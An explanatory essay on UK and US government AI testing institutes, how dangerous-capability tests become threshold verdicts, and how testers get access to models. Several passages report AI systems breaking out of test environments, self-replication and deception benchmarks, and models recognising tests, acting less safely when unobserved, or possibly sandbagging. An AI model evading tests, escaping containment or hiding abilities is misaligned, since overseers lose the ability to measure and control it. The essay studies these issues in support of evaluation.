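# Government AI testing institutes: measuring dangerous capabilities or judging when a line is crossed

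## What government AI testing institutes do

Government AI testing institutes are public bodies that test the most advanced AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, often before the models are released to the public. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. AISI and CAISI can test a model and report their findings, but they cannot block its release. They usually get early access to a model only because its developer has agreed to it.

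This arrangement came under pressure in 2026, as models grew more capable and legislators in both countries asked what happens when testers find something alarming. One possible answer is that the institutes should keep measuring and leave the rest to others, and another is that they should also rule on whether a model has crossed a danger line.

### Frontier models, dangerous capabilities and capability lines

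A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools by its ability to serve many purposes instead of one task. That breadth makes testing hard. A program that reads X-rays has a known purpose, so its maker can check whether it does that job. A model trained to write software may also be good at finding security holes in other people's software, and its developer may not know how good until somebody tests it.

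A dangerous capability is a model ability that could enable severe harm, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Testers worry most about cyberattacks, help with making biological or chemical weapons, and autonomous action. In autonomous action, a model pursues a goal over many steps without human control, and may deceive its operators or copy itself to other computers. This could do damage without a malicious user, while the other two dangers usually involve a person misusing the model.

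*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites earlier AISI tests in which models completed cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years' experience. Models also succeeded more than 60% of the time on benchmark tasks for self-replication, although replication in the real world remained unlikely. By November 2026, the Commons committee could point to incidents outside the benchmarks in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

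Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters on top, so a public version may decline to do things that the underlying model can do. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

A capability line, also called a capability threshold, is a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards or limits should take effect. A model might cross a line if it could give someone with ordinary scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer would then have to strengthen the model's protections before release or hold it back.

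AI companies wrote most of the existing lines themselves, in policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Rost points out that under these policies the companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results. He also cites a comparison by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, which found no common threshold for what counts as dangerous. Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models, each correct under its own policy.

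### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It was to test models, carry out safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

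The paper also explained why a government should do this work. Developers followed no common standard in their safety research, and outsiders could not verify the results of the companies' internal tests. Some tests also require knowledge that the state guards closely. For example, a tester needs to know what makes a chemical weapon work to judge whether a model's advice on one would work.

In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. The technology secretary told Parliament that the new name better reflected the team's longstanding focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias (statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025). That account understates the change, because the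 founding paper had listed biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy among the things the institute would probably test for.

AISI has since changed departments too. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists AISI among the responsibilities that the Cabinet Office took over. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* places AISI more specifically in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, alongside a taskforce responsible for spreading AI through the public sector. Ministers could make all these changes without a vote because, as Rost observes, they had created the institute by their own decision and no statute defines it.

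The AI Security Institute now says its mission is to understand the dangers of advanced AI and the possible remedies better than anyone else in the world, so that governments can protect the public. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the institute had "over a hundred" technical experts. Later in October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards.

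### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the British one, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety" as the British institute had already done.

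Lutnick designated CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems, joint research and developing good practice. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It also convened the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government, to give feedback on the work. CAISI's mandate is also commercial. The 2027 budget request in NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* would expand it to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure the country's "technological and marketplace dominance" over foreign competitors. These goals give CAISI some reason to be reluctant to find an American product dangerous, though nothing in the request instructs it to be lenient.

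CAISI has a small budget. Congress allowed it "up to $10,000,000" for fiscal 2026, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. NIST has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, estimates that it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

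In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) writes that CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has had about $30 million in total since 2024, which he calls about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. The comparison is loose because Rasser does not state the period for the British figure, and it predates the extra £120 million. But the gap in size is clear, and it matters for any proposal to give CAISI more duties.

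### Five jobs between a dangerous model and a decision

Suppose a company has built a model that may be able to break into a well-defended business network without human help. Before anything happens to that model on safety grounds, somebody has to set a line for how much hacking ability is too much. Somebody has to measure the model's ability, perhaps by running it on practice networks and recording how far it gets. Somebody then has to judge whether the measurements put the model over the line, and decide the consequence, which could be a delay, release to a few vetted customers, stronger safeguards or nothing. If the company doesn't want to comply, somebody has to enforce the decision.

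Different people can do each of these jobs, although the everyday phrase "fails a safety test" makes them easy to confuse. For an American company planning to release the hacking model in both countries in December 2026, the jobs are divided roughly as follows.

| Job | In the UK | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the line | The company, in its own safety policy | The company; for cyber abilities, the federal government also has a classified threshold |
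| Measuring the model | The company, and AISI if the company grants access | The company, and CAISI or other agencies if the company grants access |
| Giving the verdict | The company | The company on its own line; the National Security Agency on the federal threshold |
| Deciding the consequence | The company | Usually the company; the Commerce Department stepped in once, in June 2026 |
| Enforcing it | No public body before release; regulators can act on unlawful uses afterwards | The Commerce Department, through export controls on disputed legal ground |

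The British column mostly lists things the company does for itself. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Such a regulator can pursue a bank or a hospital that uses AI unlawfully, but it has far fewer means of addressing the dangers an unreleased model could pose in anyone's hands. The Commons committee lists several gaps in British law, including the lack of powers of access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims and a power to stop a model.

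Testing institutes are sometimes blamed for not doing things outside their remit. In a Commons exchange of May 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images. AISI could not have prevented this because it has no authority to demand changes to a model, however bad the test results. Dodds concluded that Britain should review its voluntary approach. That conclusion concerns how test results are judged, what consequences follow and how they are enforced, which more or better testing would not address.

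American practice has shown the opposite fault, a severe consequence with no visible measurement or verdict behind it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models, which led the company to switch them off worldwide. Rasser complains that the government acted on a competitor's private report, with no independent validation and no public written record. He concludes that Congress must create both a credible body to evaluate models and a legal power to act on its findings, because neither is enough alone.

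State law does little to fill the gap. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report certain incidents, but Rost notes that it gives the state no authority over whether they release a model.

### Advisor, arbiter and rule-setter

An advisor tests models and reports measurements, leaving the verdict and its consequences to others. An arbiter's verdict settles whether a model has crossed a line. The rule-setter decides where the line lies and what must happen when a model crosses it. Enforcement requires binding power, the legal authority to compel access, information, changes or a halt, which a government can give to the arbiter or to someone else.

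By these definitions AISI and CAISI are advisors. AISI's founding paper describes it as "not a regulator" and gives it no responsibility for release decisions, and AISI does not certify models as safe. For most of the lines that now exist, the companies both set the rule and judge whether it has been crossed, which critics consider the least defensible feature of the system. There are small signs that these roles are changing. Narayan wants AISI to play a significant part in shaping technical standards, and if those standards ended up defining a line, AISI would have helped set the rule, even if a minister signed it.

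An arbiter can declare that a model has crossed a line without having any power to act on that judgment. Nuclear inspection, which Rost examines as a possible template for AI, works much like this. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency take measurements, and the agency's Board of Governors can find a country in breach of its obligations and refer the case to the United Nations Security Council, which decides on sanctions. The board's finding carries weight because it is public and because others have agreed to treat it as authoritative, but it does not guarantee results. For example, the board found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the underlying violations.

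An AI institute in that position would depend heavily on its freedom to publish, because a verdict that stays inside government can guide officials but can't put public pressure on a company or warn its customers. CAISI's freedom to publish is in question. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

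Rost points out another limit of the nuclear comparison. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but a test of an AI model can show only that a capability is present. It cannot prove that the capability is absent, because a better prompt or more time might have brought it out. An AI arbiter could therefore be much more confident in announcing that a model had crossed a line than in announcing that it had not.

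## How a test result becomes a finding that a line has been crossed

A test of an AI model produces a number, but most capability lines are written in words. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the cyber lines in three leading companies' policies, and none of them contains a score. OpenAI's "High" line includes models that can automate "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives enough help with major cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic had said it did not yet know where its cyber line should be, and its February 2026 policy dropped the category.

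OpenAI defines its line by what a model can do, and Google DeepMind by how much harm would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore cross OpenAI's line without crossing Google DeepMind's. Even when applying one company's wording, testers still have to decide such things as how well defended a "reasonably hardened" target has to be. Deciding whether a model has crossed a line takes several steps, and each involves a choice that test data do not settle.

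### Turning the words into a task

Suppose that, under a rule, a model crosses a line if it "gives meaningful help to a novice" who wants to break into a company's network. The novice could be a teenager with no training, or a professional programmer who has never attacked anything. The help could be meaningful compared with a search engine, or with the AI models that anyone can already download. No experiment can show which of these the rule-setter meant, and the choice depends partly on how much risk the rule-setter will accept.

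*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the decision the test is meant to inform. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. If the official worries about developers who already work at a power plant, the test needs to measure whether the model can help them move between computers inside the network. The model's skill at researching the plant from outside hardly matters. The official might draw the line at a model that can help them do this without standard security software noticing. An official who worried about outsiders would need a different test.

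The tester then needs a proxy task, a safe stand-in for the harm, because nobody can let a model attack a real power plant. For the novice, a close stand-in is a human uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a harmless but similar task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies take too long to run for every danger, so testers rely heavily on automated tests such as capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. In 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, because they do not mirror how people really use a model.

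A proxy can overstate or understate what a model can do. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test in which a model must find a flaw in a piece of software. If the flaw is publicly known, the model may remember it from training or look it up online, and then the test doesn't measure its ability to discover flaws. Cutting off the internet prevents the model from looking it up, but real attackers have the internet, so the tester has to choose which distortion to accept.

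Google DeepMind's kind of line requires a further step, from measuring ability to estimating harm. Anterola and colleagues estimate yearly harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success, and then compare the totals with and without AI. A hacking test helps estimate only the chance of success. The other figures must come from elsewhere, and they vary widely. One estimate that the paper uses puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues offer their own cyber values only as illustrations, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

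### Deciding how hard to try

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can in a test. A tester can rewrite the prompts, give the model software tools, switch off its safeguards, train it further on similar tasks, or let it work for longer.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and their AISI colleagues gave up to 12 models much larger token budgets than usual to study what happens when models can work for longer. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so a token budget limits how much work it can do. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased the success rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the gain varied widely between models and the test used only 12 problems. On a set of software engineering tasks,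 nearly doubling an already large budget added just 0.3 points. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag hacking tasks, by contrast, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

A hacking score from such a test is therefore one point on a curve that rises with the testers' effort. The curve can't show how much effort a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service would make. A line about novices suggests testing with ordinary prompts and a modest budget, and a line about hostile states suggests far more of both effort and money. Testers can also overstate a model's ability by tuning their prompts on the same tasks that they later score, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

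McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets instead of one score at one budget. This especially helps an advisor, because whoever gives the verdict can then pick the budget that fits the attacker they have in mind.

### From a score to an error range: an invented example

Suppose a rule-setter puts the line at 50% success on a simulated network attack. A tester runs the model 20 times, and it takes over the network in 8 of them, a score of 40%.

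A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so a score of eight out of 20 doesn't establish that the model is below the line. A model whose true success rate was exactly 50% would score eight or fewer in about a quarter of such tests.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated tests, captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a version that works fairly well with small numbers of runs. If p is the share of successful runs, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), its two ends are:

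(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 8 successes in 20 runs, this gives a range of about 22% to 61%. The line at 50% falls inside it.

Suppose a test result has a confidence interval of 22% to 61%. If the rule is that the line is crossed only when the lower bound is above 50%, the tester cannot declare it crossed. If the rule is that the model is cleared only when the upper bound is below 50%, the tester cannot clear the model either. Both rules sound careful, and both use the same data and the same level of confidence.

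More runs would narrow the interval. If the model kept succeeding 40% of the time, the upper bound would fall below 50% after about 100 runs. But the interval accounts only for chance variation between runs. It would be just as narrow if the simulated network were nothing like a real one, or if the tester had used a bad prompt in all 100.

Whether a model crosses the line also depends on how testers score it. The success rate per attempt is a sensible measure if an attacker gets only one chance. But an attacker who can retry easily without getting caught would care more about the chance of succeeding at least once. A model that succeeds 40% of the time would succeed at least once in five independent attempts 92% of the time, and on that measure it is far over the line.

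### The burden of proof

When the interval straddles the line, the outcome depends on whether the tester has to show that the model is above the line or the developer has to show that it is below. The table shows how four results from 20 runs would be judged under each rule.

| Successes in 20 runs | 95% Wilson interval | Tester must show it is above 50% | Developer must show it is below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
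| 5 | 11% to 47% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 8 | 22% to 61% | Not crossed | Treated as crossed |
| 12 | 39% to 78% | Not crossed | Treated as crossed |
| 15 | 53% to 89% | Crossed | Crossed |

Depending on the burden of proof, a model that succeeds in as many as 14 of 20 attacks could avoid a finding against it, and one that succeeds in as few as 6 could face restrictions. Whoever sets that burden is therefore partly judging whether the line has been crossed, even if somebody else runs the test and signs the verdict.

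A tester could report that the result is undetermined instead of deciding whether the line has been crossed. This is honest, and for an advisor it may be the right answer. But the developer still wants to know whether it can release the model. Allowing the release puts the burden of proof on the tester, while requiring the developer to wait puts it on the developer.

The sensible choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do, which the 20 runs don't measure. Gekker and colleagues note that missing a critical ability could lead to gravely risky decisions, while an overly strict test could hold back useful models and lose testers the trust they will need when a real danger appears. A rule-setter might reasonably put the burden of proof on the developer for biological weapons and on the tester for a milder harm.

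### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

The AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, shows how a government tester handles these steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In one, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run and averaged the results over five runs.

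The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from beginning to end. The attack on AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. In 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each, Mythos Preview finished the attack 3 times and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system.

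AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once given access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because its test ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs. It did not define a capability line or say whether the model had crossed one.

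A reader who wanted a verdict would have had to supply the missing steps. Three successes in ten runs give a Wilson interval of about 11% to 60%, so the result again couldn't have shown whether a line at 50% had been crossed. Nor could it have settled whether the model met OpenAI's wording, because the proxy was a weakly defended network, not a "reasonably hardened" target. The companies' own decisions weren't a reliable guide either. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too powerful for general release, while OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) considered equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

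By December the statistical problem had largely gone away. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a tougher network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the last one. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, which is evidence that the range was not easy. Twelve successes out of 12 give an interval of about 76% to 100% for the success rate, well above a 50% line whoever has the burden of proof.

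But the result still doesn't settle whether the model has crossed a line defined in words. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the test measured what the model can do rather than what a member of the public could do with it. Somebody would have to decide whether a network with strong controls but no staff on watch is "reasonably hardened", and how much the head start mattered. Britain's cyber-defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, stated its judgment in stronger language than is normal in a test report in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

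### Why failing to find an ability is weaker evidence

Failing a test cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, as Rost noted in comparing AI tests with nuclear inspections. Even if sampling error is the only source of uncertainty, zero successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 28%.

Testing time is often short because developers want to release their models. In 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described a system in which quick automated tests take a few days, fuller ones one to two weeks, and the most thorough several weeks. A worrying result at one stage triggers the next, so if the quick tests miss a dangerous ability, the thorough ones may never happen. AISI said that how far the quick tests can substitute for the thorough ones is an open scientific question.

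Under-elicitation is the second reason for caution, because a model can fail a test without lacking the skill being tested. When Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", AISI explained in April that it had got stuck on ordinary computer systems within the range, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial controls. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer saved version of the same model solved "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. The newer version may have been better, so this doesn't prove that AISI under-elicited the old one. But a certificate issued in April stating that Mythos Preview could not attack industrial systems would have been out of date by May.

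Models can also recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), whose team included two AISI researchers, showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Because the models were asked directly, the results do not show that they consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

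Researchers disagree about whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning led to less. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, though this is only a correlation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as before. But work cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) suggests that knowing about tests may make models behave more safely even when they never mention it.

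These findings mostly concern how models choose to behave rather than what they can do. For a capability line, the worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. None of the experiments above shows a model hiding its hacking skills from a government tester. But sandbagging would look like ordinary failure, so a tester has to rule it out before clearing a model. Ruling it out is unnecessary when the tester has already watched the model take over a network. Recognising a test can also raise scores, for example when a model finds the answer key online, so a tester has to check how a model succeeded before counting the success.

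### Is the science still too young?

In 2024 the AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent tests to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. It also admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

Some of this has improved quickly. AISI has moved from short puzzles to whole simulated networks, uses older models as controls, and can show how scores rise with budget. Researchers can also measure how easily models recognize a given test as a test.

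Testing practice in the wider field is less impressive. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used error ranges or statistical tests when comparing results. The figure suggests that an arbiter could not simply adopt the field's usual methods, though it doesn't measure the quality of AISI's own, since many of those benchmarks have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. Governments also lack a common procedure. Raconteur reported in February 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to the differences between British and American tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment (whether its aims matched its developers' intentions) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

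AISI's 2024 view that nobody can yet certify a frontier model as safe still holds. But it is a poor argument against judging that a model has crossed a specific line, because that judgment requires a tester to show that an ability is present. In cyber, testers can now sometimes show this very convincingly by having a model attack a simulated network and seeing whether it takes the network over. In biology, they have to rely on less direct measures, so a verdict would be weaker.

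### Can a tester measure without judging?

Testers make judgments when they choose the proxy, the budget, the number of runs and the definition of success, and these judgments can change which side of a line a model falls on. Keeping the institutes as advisors therefore doesn't literally limit them to measurement, although that is one argument for keeping them in that role.

If the rule-setter fixes the line in advance and states the decision rule, the tester has little left to decide. Gekker and colleagues argue that experts should settle thresholds when they design a test, because disputes at that stage do much less damage than disputes over a finished result. In the invented example, a rule-setter could have specified the network, the token budget, 100 runs and the burden of proof before testing began. The tester would then apply the rule mechanically. In 2024, AISI said that it eventually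 wanted to define in advance which results would count as above each threshold. It was already writing down its methods and the expected form of its claims before testing a model.

This reply is mostly right, but it works better for some choices than for others. A rule-setter can specify the burden of proof in one sentence, but elicitation is harder to specify because good testers adapt their methods to each model. AISI's advance plans covered the general approach to elicitation but left out the final prompts and settings, since nobody could know them before trying the model. Banning testers from adapting their methods would limit their discretion but make the test worse at finding dangerous abilities.

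Testers also need judgment when accidents affect a run. Suppose four of the 12 failed runs in the invented example had a network fault. If the tester leaves them out, the score rises from 8 out of 20 to 8 out of 16, which is exactly 50%. A good rule would say in advance what to do with faulty runs, but someone still has to decide whether the fault caused the failure. Outsiders can check that decision if the tester publishes the rule and the records of each run. They can't if the rule is secret, like the classified threshold the US government uses for cyber abilities.

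Rules set in advance also become outdated. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Once several models succeed in every run, the range can no longer show which is more dangerous, and a rule-setter who cares about the difference needs a new range and a new line. The rule-setter must then revisit every choice about attackers, budgets and burdens, perhaps after only a few months. The testers who built the range will often be the people best able to advise on those choices, so even an institute that never gives a verdict is likely to help write the rule.

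## How the institutes get access to models

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Testers depend on the developer for this access and for much else that makes a pre-release test useful, and neither AISI nor CAISI can force a developer to provide any of it.

### What a tester needs

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. A tester who receives one several weeks before launch can report a problem while there is still time to fix it. But the model may keep improving after that snapshot. AISI saw an early version of Mythos Preview fail on a practice network that a newer version succeeded on a month later. Ideally, a tester with an early snapshot also gets the final one.

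Testers also need a version of the model with safeguards on or off, depending on what they are testing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model launched in September 2026, refusals lowered the scores in several tests of help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic therefore took some scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, though even that version occasionally refused. But to test whether the safeguards work, evaluators need a version that has them. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions with safety training, without it, or both.

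For a government, computing power is a smaller obstacle than time. AISI's ten attacks on "The Last Ones" used up to 100 million tokens each, or up to a billion in all. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a billion tokens would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. Time is limited because the developer sets the launch date. METR (2026), the independent evaluator, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release, while AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks.

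Testers often rely on information from the developer too. When METR assessed how much Mythos 5.1 could help with AI research, much of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, and Anthropic let it read the model's reasoning in those tests. METR then drafted a public summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. This access is useful, but the tester has to trust figures it hasn't checked.

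AISI has sometimes had deeper access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with configurations it did not offer the public and internal security information. The researchers also tried to get around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings.

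### From pledges to signed agreements

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised the government early or priority access to their models. The access was for research into the models' risks, according to Newsio's *Britain expands AI Safety Institute to San Francisco amid scrutiny* (2024). That November, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, governments and leading companies agreed to work together on testing new models before release.

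By the following spring, people disagreed about whether the companies were keeping these promises. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the British institute test their latest models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. It was hard to tell who had broken a promise, because the pledge Sunak described did not specify a version of the model or set a deadline, so "early" access could mean a month or a day before public release. The test results the institute published in May 2024 did not help outsiders judge, because they did not name the models.

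American officials put more in writing. In August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. Such memoranda usually record intentions that neither party can enforce in court.

The Trump administration kept these arrangements but renegotiated them. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said these built on earlier partnerships, which officials had revised to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not make clear whose agreements had changed. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes the three new agreements as renegotiated. But a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward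 safety* said the 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", so the revision covered at least those two. The additions gave CAISI agreements with five of the largest American developers.

### What the agreements oblige a company to do

NIST has described the agreements in general terms. They allow CAISI to evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do research with the companies. They also provide for sharing information and for "voluntary product improvements", meaning CAISI can point out a weakness but the company decides whether to fix it.

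The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where government experts can use secret knowledge without exposing it to the company or the public. Nextgov/FCW reported that CAISI would test the models in such environments, but NIST's wording only allows for it. The results of classified tests are harder for anyone outside government to check.

NIST's announcement includes no minimum testing period, no deadline for handing over a model, and no penalty for withholding one. It also does not define which new models count. NIST said the drafters had left room to respond quickly to advances in AI. That flexibility is sensible when models change every few months, but it makes it harder to show that a company has broken its agreement.

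CAISI's more than 40 evaluations are evidence that the companies cooperate. They are weaker evidence that the companies give access before release, because NIST's count appears to include models already on the market. NIST also did not break the count down by company, so readers can't tell whether some developers submit every model and others only a few.

Companies have reasons to take part anyway. They get free work from specialists, some of whom know things companies aren't allowed to know, and they can fix problems before customers find them. Industry also prefers this arrangement to the likely alternatives. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the May agreements for confirming CAISI's role in bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis".

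### The law on compelling access

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it would need legislation to get that power. In the summer of 2026 the government saw no urgent need for such legislation. Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters journalist Sandle in August that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States could match this. He said the government would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough. Some British proposals for a regulator would make access compulsory.

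CAISI has no such power either, and the White House may not be able to create it by executive order. Ball and Frazier (2026) examined this question in *Kicking the Tires*, when the Trump administration was considering a review system that would give the government first access to new models. They considered three laws that a president might invoke and quickly dismissed two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably reject such a stretched reading of them.

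The third, the Defense Production Act, is a more serious candidate. Congress passed it in 1950 so that the government could get what it needed from industry in an emergency. President Biden relied on it for a 2023 order requiring AI model testing, which Trump rescinded in 2025. One part of the Act lets the president give defence contracts priority, and another allows loans and grants for critical goods. The closest fit is a power to gather information from companies, including by inspecting their books, records and property. Ball and Frazier argue that this power exists mainly to find weak points in national defence supply chains, and that making a company hand over an AI model does not fit neatly within it.

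Their reading is plausible but untested. They call it preliminary and say the question is hard to assess until the administration explains its own legal theory. The Commerce Department's use of export controls a month later shows that the government can restrict a model without an AI-specific law. But the power to block a model's export is different from the power to require a company to submit it for testing, though the threat of export controls might persuade a company to do so.

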